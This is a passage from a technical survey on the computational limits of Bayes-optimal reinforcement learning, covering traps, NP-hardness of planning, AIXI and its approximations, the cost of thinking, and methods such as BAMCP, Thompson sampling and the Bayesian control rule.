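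An ordinary MDP breaks the requirements more thoroughly, because an action moves the agent to a new state and changes what every other action can do. Duff and Barto propose a workaround. Each action from the current state begins an excursion that lasts until the agent returns to that state. The agent treats these excursions as if they were separate machines, computes their indices and takes the action with the highest index. They report no experiments. They also note that their model gives no value to information if the agent never returns to the state, so it does not help where a step cannot be undone.

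### When mistakes are permanent

A *trap* is a state or action that causes losses the agent can never recover. Whether an environment contains traps largely determines whether a method that needs little computation can replace exact planning.

Suppose first that the agent can recover from any mistake, and that the prior is an explicit list of small MDPs with a probability for each. The agent can use *posterior sampling*: it draws one MDP from its current beliefs, follows the optimal policy for that MDP for a while, updates its beliefs, and draws again. Each draw requires it to solve one ordinary MDP, which takes polynomial time. Sometimes it draws the wrong MDP and acts badly, but it can recover and learn from the mistake. Over a long enough horizon, its average reward comes close to that of the Bayes-optimal policy.

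Theorists measure the shortfall by *regret*, the reward an agent loses compared with one that knew the environment from the start. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of AI alignment, has derived regret bounds for agents that get no resets, assuming there are no traps. *Entropic regret I* bounds the average regret in deterministic environments. The bound shrinks as the cube root of 1 − γ, so making the agent's effective horizon a thousand times as long cuts the bound by a factor of ten. *Dimensional regret without resets* derives a bound that scales with certain measures of how hard the environments are to learn, rather than with the number of states and actions.

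Traps make posterior sampling dangerous. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.5 per step and has a button it has never pressed. Pressing the button permanently raises the reward to 1 per step with probability 0.01, and permanently reduces it to 0 with probability 0.99. Pressing therefore gives an average of only 0.01 per step, so the Bayes-optimal agent leaves the button alone. A posterior-sampling agent presses it as soon as it samples the favourable environment, which happens in about one draw in 100. The agent learns nothing about the button until it presses it, so this probability stays the same from draw to draw, and after 1,000 draws the agent has almost certainly pressed.

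Traps also make regret a poor standard. Suppose one of two identical doors leads to a reward of 1 per step and the other to no reward forever, and the agent must choose without knowing which is which. Every policy then loses half the available reward on average, however long the horizon. The Bayes-optimal policy is still well defined (either door is optimal), so it is the natural standard. But it is hard to find, even when the environment is known to be one of a short list of tiny ones.

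A corridor with n junctions illustrates why exact planning fails. At each junction, the agent turns left or right. Its prior assigns equal probability to m possible layouts. In each layout, a few turns, such as left at junction 3 or right at junction 8, lead to a garden where the agent earns a reward of 1 per step forever. Any other turn leads to the next junction or, at the last junction, to a pit where the agent earns nothing forever. Each layout is a deterministic MDP with n + 2 states and would be easy to solve if the agent knew which layout it was in.

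Until the agent reaches the garden or the pit, it can only follow a sequence of n turns. If one sequence reaches the garden in every layout, the Bayes-optimal agent follows it. If none does, every policy ends in the pit with probability at least 1/m. Each layout represents a clause, such as "left at 3 or right at 8", and a sequence that reaches the garden in every layout is an assignment that satisfies every clause. Finding a policy whose chance of success is within 1/m of the best is therefore NP-hard.

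The gap can be made much wider. Even with three good turns in each layout, it is NP-hard to distinguish corridors that some sequence always solves from corridors in which no sequence works in more than 90 per cent of layouts. Suppose the agent must pass through 25 corridors of the same kind in a row, each with its own independently drawn layout, and a failure in any of them leads to the pit. If the corridors are of the second kind, the agent gets through all 25 with probability at most 0.9²⁵, or about 7 per cent. The list now has m²⁵ entries, which is still polynomial in m. So unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time planner can guarantee a tenth of the Bayes-optimal reward on every such list.

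If the pit led back to the start, the single corridor would be easy. The agent would pick any layout it had not ruled out and follow a sequence that works there. Each failure would eliminate at least one layout, so the agent would reach the garden within m attempts. An unknown MDP is a POMDP whose hidden part never changes, but without a way back to the start, that alone does not make planning easier than in the general case.

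A planner can always find the environment with the largest product of probability and best achievable reward, and follow the optimal policy for that environment. If rewards are never negative and the list has N environments, this policy earns at least 1/N of the Bayes-optimal reward. The corridors rule out guaranteeing any fixed fraction, but they do not determine how quickly the best possible guarantee must shrink as the list grows.

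Some priors with traps still allow safe learning. People often learn about irreversible actions without taking them, by reading the label or testing a small sample. An agent could do something similar if every environment on its list came with a set of actions known to be harmless there. It would take only actions that are harmless in every environment it had not yet ruled out, and the permitted set would grow as it learned. Such an agent never presses the button, but it also refuses a gamble with a 1 per cent risk of a trap and a huge prize, which a Bayes-optimal agent would accept. And a designer cannot in general check in advance whether a prior allows safe learning, since in the corridor that means determining whether any one sequence works in every layout.

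### How long the uncertainty lasts

Once the agent knows which environment it is in, it only has to solve an ordinary MDP. Arumugam and Singh (2022) use this fact to define a measure of difficulty in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*. When there are finitely many possible environments, the *information horizon* of a policy is the first step by which the agent is certain which environment it is in, whatever has happened so far. The information horizon of the whole problem, written I, is the largest value over all policies.

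If I is finite, the planner needs hyperstates only for the first I steps. After that, it can use the values found by solving each listed MDP separately. With 5 environments of 10 states and 4 actions each, a grid of 10,000 beliefs, a horizon of 1,000 steps and I = 20, ordinary backward induction over hyperstates takes about 20 billion operations, while this method takes about 400 million.

The measure reflects the fact that a long horizon matters much less when the uncertainty ends early, but its definition is too strict. A single policy that avoids learning makes I infinite, and most problems have such a policy. In the binary tree, for example, an agent can visit the same empty leaf forever. Noise has the same effect. If a slot machine pays out with probability either 0.5 or 0.6, no finite run of wins and losses can prove which, so I is infinite. Arumugam and Singh acknowledge that the maximum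 over all policies may be too severe and suggest using a smaller class of policies.

They also merge beliefs that lie within a distance δ of one another. This rounds near-certainty up to certainty and can make an infinite information horizon finite, but the guarantee is weak. With rewards between 0 and 1, the loss from step h of a horizon of H is at most 4δ(H − h)(H − h + 1)². Guaranteeing a loss below 1 over 100 steps requires δ to be under about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, which with five environments means more than 10²⁴ separate beliefs. The true loss may be far smaller than the bound.

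*Bayes-CPACE* (Lee, Choudhury and colleagues, 2018) reduces the computation by covering only the beliefs that the agent can reach from its prior. It estimates the value of a belief from nearby samples, and the number of samples it needs depends on the size of the reachable region. This helps an agent whose evidence quickly favours a few environments, but the number of beliefs still grows when many environments remain plausible.

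### A prior over every program

All these methods assume that someone has listed the possible environments. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, removes that assumption by taking every computable environment as a possibility. Its full class is slightly wider and includes every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, some of which may stop producing percepts altogether. (A *percept* e is an observation together with its reward r.) Each environment ν has a positive weight w(ν), set by a universal computer that favours short programs, and AIXI predicts with the weighted sum:

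ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ_ν w(ν) · ν(percepts | actions)

It then plans by expectimax. With a lifetime of m steps, its action at step t is the one that achieves the first maximum in

max over aₜ Σ over eₜ … max over aₘ Σ over eₘ (rₜ + … + rₘ) · ξ(eₜ … eₘ | history, aₜ … aₘ)

This is the calculation from the workshop example with a far larger prior. Leike and Hutter prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that no program can carry it out exactly.

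The proof that AIXI is incomputable is by contradiction. Suppose a program computed AIXI's actions. Another program could then run an environment that gives a reward of 0 for as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and 1 at every step after the first departure. This environment is computable, so AIXI gives it some positive weight w. If AIXI follows its own policy, it receives no reward, and the future reward it expects from continuing eventually falls below w. But departing has an expected value of at least w, because the environment is consistent with everything observed so far and has lost no weight. AIXI would therefore depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

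An incomputable ideal can still be useful. A quantity is *limit computable* if some program produces a series of guesses that converges to the right answer, even if nobody can tell when the guesses have become good. Such a program is an *anytime algorithm*, meaning its user can stop it at any moment and take the current guess. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must be at least limit computable, since otherwise no ordinary program could approach it.

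AIXI's original definition for an infinite horizon fails the condition for two reasons. One is that two actions may be exactly equally good. Increasingly accurate estimates of their values never confirm the tie, so the program may keep switching between them. Accepting any action whose value is within a small ε of the best solves this.

The other reason is that the original definition counts only the rewards in futures that go on forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 followed by endless zeros. The original AIXI chooses the second action. This choice is odd, and the definition also forces the planner to work out which environments never end, which no anytime algorithm can do in general. Leike and Hutter replace it with a recursive definition that adds up rewards as they arrive, so the agent chooses the first action.

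| Version of AIXI | Exact choice | Choice within ε of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Finite lifetime | Not computable | Limit computable |
| Infinite horizon, original definition | Not limit computable | Not limit computable |
| Infinite horizon, recursive definition | Not computable | Limit computable |

The results in the middle row hold for particular universal computers. Leike and Hutter do not settle whether AIXI is limit computable for the exact choice in the other two rows.

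Someone building an approximation can use the table to choose a target. A program designed to approximate the original infinite-horizon AIXI may never settle near it, however long it runs. With the recursive definition and a small tolerance ε, the program's choices eventually come within ε of the best. But no general formula gives the running time needed, and a user who stops the program after a year has no guarantee about the action it recommends.

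Near-optimal discounted planning in a known, computable environment is computable, so the remaining incomputability comes from the prior. AIXItl and MC-AIXI, the practical descendants of AIXI, therefore restrict the programs or environments they consider. If a designer limits the prior to a finite list of computable environments, the agent can be computed in principle, but the list may include environments where a corridor ends in a pit.

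## Why the modelling of computation is a separate problem

The hardness results rule out exact planning in general, but they don't establish what an agent should do instead. The natural answer is to get as close to the Bayes-optimal policy as time allows. The agent then has to judge whether another second of calculation would improve its decision enough to justify the delay. Exact Bayesian theory can't help with this, because it assumes the agent already knows the result of every calculation, so calculating has no value.

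### Logical omniscience

An agent is *logically omniscient* if it knows everything that follows from what it knows. *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (Lipman, 1999) illustrates the assumption of logical omniscience with a choice between $100 and a box. According to a blackboard, the box is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1, and otherwise holds $200. Even if the digit is not 1, a cautious person who cannot work it out might take the $100.

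The standard theory cannot account for her caution. It represents an uncertain option as paying different amounts in different possible states of the world, and those states must be logically consistent. The digits of √2 are the same in every consistent state, so the box pays $200 in all of them, and the theory treats it as a certain $200.

The same assumption makes thinking worthless. Suppose an agent can find out which of several results k holds before it chooses an action a. The value of finding out is

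Σₖ P(k) · maxₐ E[reward | a, k] − maxₐ E[reward | a]

For the workshop manager's test, the first term is 5.1 and the second is 1, so the test is worth 4.1 to her. Now let k be the result of a calculation from things she already believes. If she is logically omniscient, she gives the true result probability 1 from the start, so learning it changes nothing, the two terms are equal, and the calculation is worth 0.

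Her comparison of the six plans was a calculation of this kind. Without it, she might well have run the job at once. The comparison led her to test first, which raised her expected reward by 3.1, but its value under the formula is zero. If thinking carries any penalty, the best choice under the formula is always to do none. The formula also cannot be used to distinguish a good way of thinking from a bad one, because under it an exhaustive search and a rule of thumb differ only in their penalties.

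Leonard Savage, whose axioms are the usual foundation of Bayesian decision theory, raised the difficulty in 1967. Someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π can comply fully with the theory only by computing the digit, even if that costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without leading to paradox. He suspected it could not, but was unable to prove it.

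Hacking replied in the same year, in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, that the problem concerns logical consequence in general. He proposed counting a statement as possible for a person until she knows that it is false, even if logic rules it out. She can then give each value of the digit a probability of 1/10. This makes her uncertainty legitimate, but she still has to decide whether computing the digit is worth the effort.

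The bet on π is older than Savage's paper. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, traces it to a book by the statistician I. J. Good. In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, Good (1950) held that a rational decision depends on the values of the possible consequences and on degrees of belief that they will occur. He later used the name *type II rationality* for maximizing expected utility while allowing for the time and effort that thinking takes. This is the right goal for a limited agent, but to pursue it the agent must estimate what a calculation is worth before doing it.

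One way to get such estimates would be to add impossible states to the theory, in which √2 has other digits, but Lipman describes problems with this approach. If any of the first 10,000 digits might take any of ten values, the theory needs at least 100,000 states, only one of which is possible. The agent must then have preferences over a vastly larger set of options, which is an odd requirement for an agent with a limited ability to compare them. It would also need sensible preferences after learning that envelope A holds $10 more than B, B holds $10 more than C, and C holds $10 more than A.

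Lipman's own solution infers an agent's beliefs from her choices. If she prefers the $100 to the box, the theorist infers that she thinks the box may be empty and adds an impossible state in which it is. This describes a limited agent in the familiar terms of probability and utility. But the theorist needs to see the choices first, so the method cannot help an agent decide whether to think.

### Two machines with the same beliefs

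Suppose two machines have the same beliefs and utilities. Each can act now on a safe plan with a utility of 0.7, or compute for ten steps and find a plan with a utility of 1.0. Each second of delay reduces the utility by 0.05. One machine runs one step per second, and the other runs ten.

| Speed | Act now | Think first |
|---|---|---|
| One step a second | 0.7 | 1.0 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 |
| Ten steps a second | 0.7 | 1.0 − 1 × 0.05 = 0.95 |

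Thinking before acting is worthwhile only for a machine that runs faster than about 1.7 steps a second, so the slow machine should act immediately and the fast one should think first. Neither the prior nor the utility function includes a machine's speed, so a theory based only on these two must give the same answer for both machines. That answer is to carry out the better plan immediately, for a reward of 1.0, which neither machine can do.

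The example assumes both machines know that thinking will succeed. Suppose instead that ten steps find the better plan with probability p, and that otherwise the machine uses the safe plan. Thinking is then worth 0.65 + 0.3p to the fast machine, which should think if p is above 1/6. It is worth 0.2 + 0.3p to the slow machine, which is less than the 0.7 from not thinking, whatever p is. But the result of ten steps of a known calculation is determined by logic, so a logically omniscient agent would set p to 0 or 1. A limited agent needs a probability in between, and logical induction is one later method for assigning it.

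Horvitz encountered this problem in practice while working on programs to advise physicians. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), he observes that the axioms of probability and utility do not specify which incomplete inference to use when a complete one would take too long. A rough method may have the higher expected value, because the complete answer may arrive too late to be of much use.

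Horvitz divides the value of running a program into two parts. The object-related part comes from better information about the case, such as the patient's likely disease. The inference-related part covers the drawbacks of the computation itself, such as delay or a recommendation that the physician cannot understand. In the two-machines example, the object-related part is 1.0 for both machines, and the inference-related part is −0.5 for the slow machine and −0.05 for the fast one. Horvitz does not assume that the total is always the sum of the two parts. For instance, the patient's condition may change while a program is running, and so may the best treatment.

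### Learning and planning on the same clock

An agent that is still learning about its environment has a harder version of the problem, because observing and planning compete for the same time. Suppose it has six seconds before it must act, and succeeds only if it has both the right model of its environment and the right plan for that model. Before it has done any work, the model and the plan are both certain to be wrong. Each second of observation halves the chance that the model is wrong, and each step of planning halves the chance that the plan is wrong. After m seconds of observation and n steps of planning, the agent succeeds with probability

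(1 − 2⁻ᵐ)(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)

How much an agent should explore depends on how fast it computes. An agent that takes one planning step a second does best, in whole seconds, to observe for three seconds and plan for three, which gives it a 77 per cent chance of success. An agent that takes ten steps a second should observe for five seconds and plan for one, which gives it a 97 per cent chance.

The exact Bayesian solution to this problem is to observe for all six seconds. The theory assumes that planning takes no time, so the agent would then succeed 98 per cent of the time. A real agent that did the same would reach the deadline without a plan and would certainly fail. The Bayes-adaptive MDP gives the ideal balance between exploration and exploitation only for an agent that can compute that balance in no time.

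Choosing how to divide the time between observing and planning also takes time. If the slow agent spends one second finding the best division of the other five, its chance of success is at most 66 per cent. If it observes for four seconds and plans for two without first working out the best division, its chance is 70 per cent.

In the two-machines example, the cost of a second was fixed in advance at 0.05. Here, a second of planning costs whatever the agent would have gained by observing instead, which depends on what it has already learned. Icard likewise analyses the cost of thought as the value of the best alternative use of the same resource. He notes that if a theorist can list every use of a resource, comparing those uses already accounts for the cost, so it doesn't have to be added separately. But virtually every process uses time, so nobody can list all its uses for a realistic agent,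 and the theorist has to assign a cost to time instead.

### Computation as one more action

A Bayesian can object that none of this needs a new theory. Thinking uses up valuable time, so "think for ten steps, then act" is just another action with an expected utility. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* reports a version of this objection as Bayesian lore. According to this lore, free information can never hurt a decision maker, and apparent exceptions involve a hidden loss. Once that loss is made explicit, Bayesian methods are ideal for trading it off against the quality of the decision. The table for the two machines seems to support this, since it is an ordinary comparison of expected rewards.

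However, the table leaves out the option of carrying out the 1.0 plan from the first second. The plan is a sequence of actions that the slow machine could physically perform. An exact Bayesian would include this option, see that it is worth 1.0, and choose it without thinking first. We leave it out because the machine needs ten steps of work to find the plan. To justify leaving it out, we have to say which policies a machine can find and how long each takes to find, which is already a model of computation.

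Someone also has to compare the remaining options, and the enlarged problem leaves out the computation this takes. With two options this hardly matters. But suppose an agent chooses among three kinds of calculation at each of ten steps, each calculation has two possible results, and each choice can depend on the results so far. The formula for counting policies then gives 3¹⁰²³, or about 10⁴⁸⁸, policies to compare. Lipman records the common complaint that such models assume the agent can solve a harder problem than the one it supposedly couldn't solve. Including the computation for this comparison would create a still larger problem, and so on in a regress.

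Icard avoids the regress by having the theorist make the comparison from outside. He scores a program π by

V(π) = U(π) − C(π)

where U is how well the program does at its task and C is the cost of running it. The agent doesn't have to know this formula or try to maximize it. A slow machine that acts at once out of habit gets the full 0.7, even if it has never compared anything.

The Bayesian objection is therefore partly right. Expected utility can still be the standard for judging limited agents, and Savage's paradox does not arise when somebody else judges the agent. But applying the standard requires a set of programs and a measure of the computation each one uses, and these do not follow from the agent's beliefs and utilities.

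### What an agent can implement

Complexity theory already measures computation, and *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) shows how much of the missing model the theory can provide. The workshop manager knew how reliable her test was. Liu's decision maker is not given such probabilities and knows only the circuit that turns the true state and some random bits into a signal. The states, actions and utilities are few and fixed, so the only difficulty is interpreting the signal.

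Suppose there are two diseases. The treatment for each is worth 10 against its own disease and 4 against the other, and a general treatment is worth 7 against both. No treatment is best for both diseases. Liu proves that in every such case, exact Bayesian choice takes more than polynomial time unless P equals PP, even if the diagnostic test has only two possible results. One can build a circuit for which the best treatment depends on whether more than half of all inputs satisfy a given formula, and deciding this is a standard hard problem.

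A doctor who ignores the test and always gives the general treatment gets at least 70 per cent of the best achievable value after every result. Unless P equals NP, no deterministic polynomial-time rule can guarantee 71 per cent after every result of every test. More generally, an efficient rule can guarantee no more than the doctor could get by ignoring the test.

Liu finds an efficient method only for the weaker goal of getting within any fixed margin of the best average reward, with any fixed level of confidence. If the number of possible signals has a known polynomial bound, the doctor can achieve this by simulating the circuit many times and counting how often each state produces each signal.

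These theorems show which guarantees an efficient rule can meet, but they don't identify the best approximation to the ideal for an agent with limited computation. A doctor who runs 100 simulations estimates a probability with a typical error of up to 0.05, and with 10,000 simulations the error falls to 0.005. Both procedures are efficient by Liu's definition, and the choice between them depends on how urgently the patient needs treatment. The two machines are also equivalent in complexity theory, because a tenfold difference in speed never turns a polynomial running time into an exponential one. Liu contrasts this approach with a 2014 model by Wilson, who gives the decision maker a fixed, finite memory. With a limit like that, one can ask which rule is best among those that fit within it.

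### Four questions for a model of computation

Any model of computation has to settle what it counts, in what unit, who chooses the computations, and when the agent pays for them.

How well a program scores depends partly on what the model of computation measures. Icard's examples of possible measures include the energy that neurons use, the steps or memory of an abstract machine, and quantities from information theory. A stored table of answers is quick to consult but takes a lot of memory, while a search may need little memory but a lot of time. The table therefore scores better under a model that counts only steps, however large the table is.

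The model then has to express steps or bytes in the same unit as reward. If each second of delay reduced reward by 0.02 instead of 0.05, the slow machine would net 0.8 by thinking and should no longer act at once. Icard notes that empirical researchers often estimate the exchange rate from behaviour. They use the same rate for every program, which makes it harder to excuse any behaviour by inventing a suitable penalty. A model can also set a limit instead of using an exchange rate. With a five-second deadline and no penalty for delay, the fast machine gets 1.0 and the slow one only 0.7.

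The agent may choose its own computations as it goes, or a designer may choose them beforehand. If each machine needed a second to decide whether to think, the fast one would end up with 0.90 and the slow one with 0.65, less than it would get by acting immediately. A designer who knew the machine's speed could save it that second by settling in advance whether it should think. But the designer then has to find a good program. Icard cites work by van Rooij and colleagues showing that finding the best program under resource limits is often as hard as the original task, and he adds that evolution faces the same obstacle.

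The best choice for the slow machine can depend on when its computation is counted. If its designer does the ten steps before the clock starts, the machine has the better plan ready and earns 1.0. If the machine has to do the steps itself, it nets only 0.5 the first time, but it can keep the plan and reuse it. Over 100 encounters with the same problem, it earns 99.5 in total, compared with 70 from the safe plan.

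## The view that computation belongs to the approximation, not to the ideal

The simplest way to handle the computation an agent needs is to leave it out of the definition of rational action. On this view, theorists first define the best behaviour for an agent with unlimited computation, and engineers then approximate it as closely as their machines allow. The view's best-known defenders are Hutter, Shane Legg (a co-founder of DeepMind) and Joel Veness.

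Mathematicians treat limits this way. The perimeter of a regular polygon inscribed in a circle, divided by the circle's diameter, is 3 for six sides and 3.1410 for 96, and it approaches π as the number of sides grows. The definition of π doesn't depend on how many sides anyone can draw, and it would be a worse definition if it did.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Hutter and Legg co-wrote, is a recent example of this view. It places AIXI at the end of a continuum of machine intelligence and describes real systems as approaching AIXI from below. The measure is the *Legg–Hutter score*, an agent's average reward over all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. According to the paper, some algorithms approximate AIXI and are guaranteed to improve with more computation, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it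 for steady gains. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately yield a recipe for a modern engine.

The comparison with thermodynamics overstates how useful AIXI is to an engineer. An engine working between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn at most half its heat into work, so an engineer knows that an engine with 40 per cent efficiency can gain at most ten percentage points. The Legg–Hutter score is incomputable, so an engineer cannot work out how far a given agent is from the limit.

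Veness and colleagues also treat AIXI as a principle, not an algorithm. A program can approximate both AIXI's prediction, which averages over all computable environments, and the expectimax planning that uses that prediction.

### Searching every short program

Hutter's own approximation, AIXItl, sidesteps both parts by looking for a good agent among all programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision. Each candidate outputs an action together with a claim about how much reward it will earn. The claims let AIXItl compare candidates, but a bad program could win by boasting. AIXItl therefore admits only programs that provably never overrate themselves, so that the claim never exceeds what the program would earn on average under AIXI's prior. It proceeds as follows:

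1. Before its first action, it goes through every possible proof up to a length of P and lists the programs that some proof certifies.
2. It discards programs longer than l bits and limits the others to t steps per decision.
3. At each decision, it runs all the remaining programs on the history so far and takes the action of the one with the highest claim.

In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, Hutter gives AIXItl a preparation time on the order of P² · 2^P and a time per decision on the order of 2^l · t. He proves that AIXItl's estimate of its own performance is at least as high as that of any program that respects both limits and has a short enough proof. A program whose estimate is too low may therefore perform better than AIXItl. The comparison also excludes programs without a short enough proof, however well they perform.

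Even for programs of only 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, AIXItl might have to run about 10³⁰ programs for every decision. Similarly, in Hutter's chess example in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, an early version of the agent beats any brute-force search that takes t steps, provided that the agent may take 2^l · t steps.

AIXItl therefore doesn't find the best agent for a budget of t steps. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter says the best conceivable result would be an agent that takes t steps and matches every other agent that takes t steps. He presents the version with the factor of 2^l as what one can realistically hope to build.

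*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) objects to giving every candidate program its own time limit. It proposes an agent that stops only at its actual deadline, which lets it try more programs. But that agent has to simulate the environment many times at every step.

### Sampling possible futures

Other approximations keep the structure of expectimax but need less computation. Expectimax averages over every possible result of an action. *Sparse sampling* instead draws a fixed number C of results at random for each action, and repeats this from each sampled result down to the horizon. It then works backwards through this smaller tree, averaging over the samples and choosing the best action at each point.

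The number of samples needed doesn't depend on how many states there are, for the same reason that an opinion poll needs no more respondents in a large country than in a small one. Suppose an agent has two actions, each with a million possible results. Exact expectimax over five steps has to consider about 3 × 10³¹ histories. Sampling ten results per action at each step reduces that to 20⁵, or 3.2 million.

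However, the number of histories is still (AC)^T, which grows exponentially with the horizon. With the same ten samples, planning ten steps ahead requires about 10¹³ histories, and planning twenty requires about 10²⁶. Guaranteeing near-optimal choices also requires C to grow with the horizon, because small errors at the bottom of the tree accumulate on the way up.

*Monte Carlo tree search* spends its samples less evenly. It runs one simulated future at a time, and each simulation has four stages:

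1. Starting from the present, the search follows the tree it has built so far. At each point it picks the action with the highest average result plus a bonus of c · √(ln N / n), where N counts visits to that point, n counts earlier choices of that action there, and c is a constant.
2. When it reaches a history that isn't in the tree, it adds it.
3. From there it plays on to the horizon with some quick, crude policy.
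4. It adds the total reward to the averages along the path.

The bonus sends simulations to actions that look good or that the search has hardly tried, so poor branches receive few of them.

Veness and colleagues used this search for the planning part of their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW. For prediction, they replaced the class of all programs with *prediction suffix trees*, which predict the next bit from the most recent bits. A tree can look further back after some recent bits than after others. There are more than 10¹⁸⁰ such trees with a depth of at most ten, yet *context tree weighting* averages over all of them exactly. At each point in the largest tree, it gives half the weight to stopping there and half to looking one bit further back:

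P(here) = ½ · P(if the tree stops here) + ½ · P(branch for 0) · P(branch for 1)

A new bit affects only the points along one path, so an update changes eleven numbers instead of 10¹⁸⁰. The restriction that makes this possible is severe, because the agent cannot learn a regularity that depends on bits further back than its maximum depth.

*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a shorter paper on the same agent, presents it as the first demonstration that AIXI's theory can yield a practical agent. The test problems included the tiger problem, a three-card form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which the agent saw only part of the maze. The agent started without knowing the rules and learned to play nearly optimally in the smaller problems. These results showed that the approach could work, although other methods could already solve the test problems.

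### Planning over beliefs without updating them

Tree search can also handle the Bayes-adaptive MDP, but the obvious version has to update the agent's beliefs at every step of every simulation. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) introduced *BAMCP*, which avoids these updates by *root sampling*. It draws one environment from the agent's current beliefs at the start of each simulation and keeps it until the simulation ends.

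The workshop example shows why this gives the right answer. Suppose the manager simulates "test, then decide" 1,000 times. About 700 simulations use a sound machine, and 630 of those pass the test. About 300 use a faulty one, and 60 of those pass. So 690 simulations reach the history "test, pass", and 630 of them, or 91 per cent, have a sound machine. That is the posterior probability, although the manager did not apply Bayes' rule after the test. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a general proof, which requires that the search's choice of actions cannot depend on which environment it has drawn.

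Guez, Silver and Dayan (2014), in *Better Optimism By Bayes*, tested BAMCP on a real data set of 8,124 mushrooms, each described by 22 attributes such as colour and odour. At each step, the agent saw a mushroom's attributes and chose whether to eat it. It received 5 for eating an edible mushroom, −15 for eating a poisonous one and 0 for ignoring either kind. Since 51.8 per cent of the mushrooms were edible, eating one at random would lose about 4.6 on average. BAMCP earned a positive return even when it started without any examples. Its prior assumed only that mushrooms come in an unknown number of clusters with similar attributes, and the data didn't come from that model. This is good evidence that planning over beliefs can work when the agent's assumptions are wrong, though it comes from a single data set.

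The theoretical support is weaker. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) states that BAMCP converges to the Bayes-optimal policy in the limit of infinitely many simulations, but Guez and colleagues acknowledge that it has no guarantee for any finite number. Unless P equals NP, no fast method could have a good guarantee for every prior, because the corridor problems include priors for which even a tenth of the optimal reward is hard to obtain.

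### Drawing a single hypothesis

Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, does not plan over beliefs. In the version Guez and colleagues describe, the agent draws a new environment from its beliefs at every step and acts as if that environment were the true one.

Posterior sampling never takes an action only to gain information. In the workshop, a manager who knew the machine was sound would run the job, and one who knew it was faulty would walk away. Testing isn't optimal in either case, so a posterior-sampling manager never tests. She runs the job with probability 0.7 and walks away with probability 0.3. Her expected reward is 0.7, compared with 4.1 for the Bayes-optimal plan.

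Frequent draws can also make the agent dither. Guez and colleagues describe an agent that starts in the middle of a corridor and doesn't know which end has the reward. If it draws a new hypothesis at every step, it wanders left and right at random. With 100 squares on each side, it takes 10,000 steps on average to reach an end, while a Bayes-optimal agent picks a direction and takes 100. Keeping each draw for longer prevents this. But on the mushroom task, where posterior sampling earned less than BAMCP with the same statistical model, keeping each draw for longer made the result worse, which Guez and colleagues attribute to the agent's slower reaction to new evidence.

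These failures depend on the problem. For slot machines, Guez and colleagues cite a proof that regret under posterior sampling grows at the slowest possible rate in the long run.

### The Bayesian control rule

Ortega and Braun (2010), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, reach a similar method by defining the problem differently. They assume that a designer has a list of possible environments, with a prior probability P(m) and an expert (a controller built for that environment) for each. Ideally, the agent would behave like the right expert from the start, but this is impossible because the designer doesn't know which environment the agent will face. Ortega and Braun therefore look for the agent that stays as close to the right expert as it can.

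They measure distance by relative entropy, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. At every step, they compare the agent's probabilities for the next action and the next observation with the expert's. They add these divergences over time and average the totals over the environments, weighted by the prior. The best adaptive agent has the smallest average.

If the agent only watched, ordinary Bayesian prediction would be the solution. The obvious extension to an agent that acts fails because it treats the agent's own actions as evidence. Suppose one expert always goes left, the other always goes right, and the agent considers them equally likely to be correct. It picks an expert at random, gets the first, and goes left. The second expert would never have gone left, so Bayes' rule would make the agent certain that the first is correct, even though the agent went left only because of its own random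 choice.

Ortega and Braun's remedy comes from the theory of causation. An action is an *intervention*, something the agent sets, so seeing it tells the agent nothing about the environment. The observation that follows is still evidence about what the action causes. In the calculation, every past action gets a probability of 1 under every hypothesis, and its factor drops out of Bayes' rule. The weight of environment m after t steps is then

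v(m) ∝ P(m) · P(o₁ | m, a₁) · P(o₂ | m, a₁o₁a₂) · … · P(oₜ | m, a₁o₁ … aₜ)

and the *Bayesian control rule* gives the probability of the next action:

P(next action) = Σₘ v(m) · P(next action | expert m)

If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and the two experts go left with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, the agent goes left with probability 0.62. Ortega and Braun prove that this is the only solution to their problem, because the distribution with the smallest average divergence from several others is always their weighted average.

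The agent follows the rule by drawing an expert according to the weights, taking that expert's next action, and updating the weights when the observation arrives. If every expert is optimal for its own environment, this is posterior sampling with a new draw at every step. The derivation explains why the agent should randomize, which looks arbitrary if the aim is to maximize expected reward.

The agent never plans over its future beliefs because it only needs to make inferences about the present. But someone still has to produce the experts, and Ortega and Braun point out that computing an optimal policy for each environment is often intractable in itself. Exact inference can also be intractable.

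*A Minimum Relative Entropy Controller for Undiscounted Markov Decision Processes* (Ortega and Braun, 2010) handles MDPs with unknown dynamics. It describes an expert by an average reward and a table giving the value of every action in every state, which avoids solving each MDP separately. Each reward the agent receives is evidence about which tables are consistent with the Bellman equation. The agent draws a table by *Gibbs sampling*, which redraws one entry at a time given all the others, and takes the best action according to that table. One pass through the table per step was enough in the paper's experiments.

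### How well the rule works

Ortega and Braun compared the rule with Gittins indices on slot machines with ten levers, over 1,000 runs of 1,000 pulls. The two performed equally well in the end, but the Gittins agent was significantly better early on, when deliberate exploration matters most. Computing its indices took several hours, while the rule needed no preparation.

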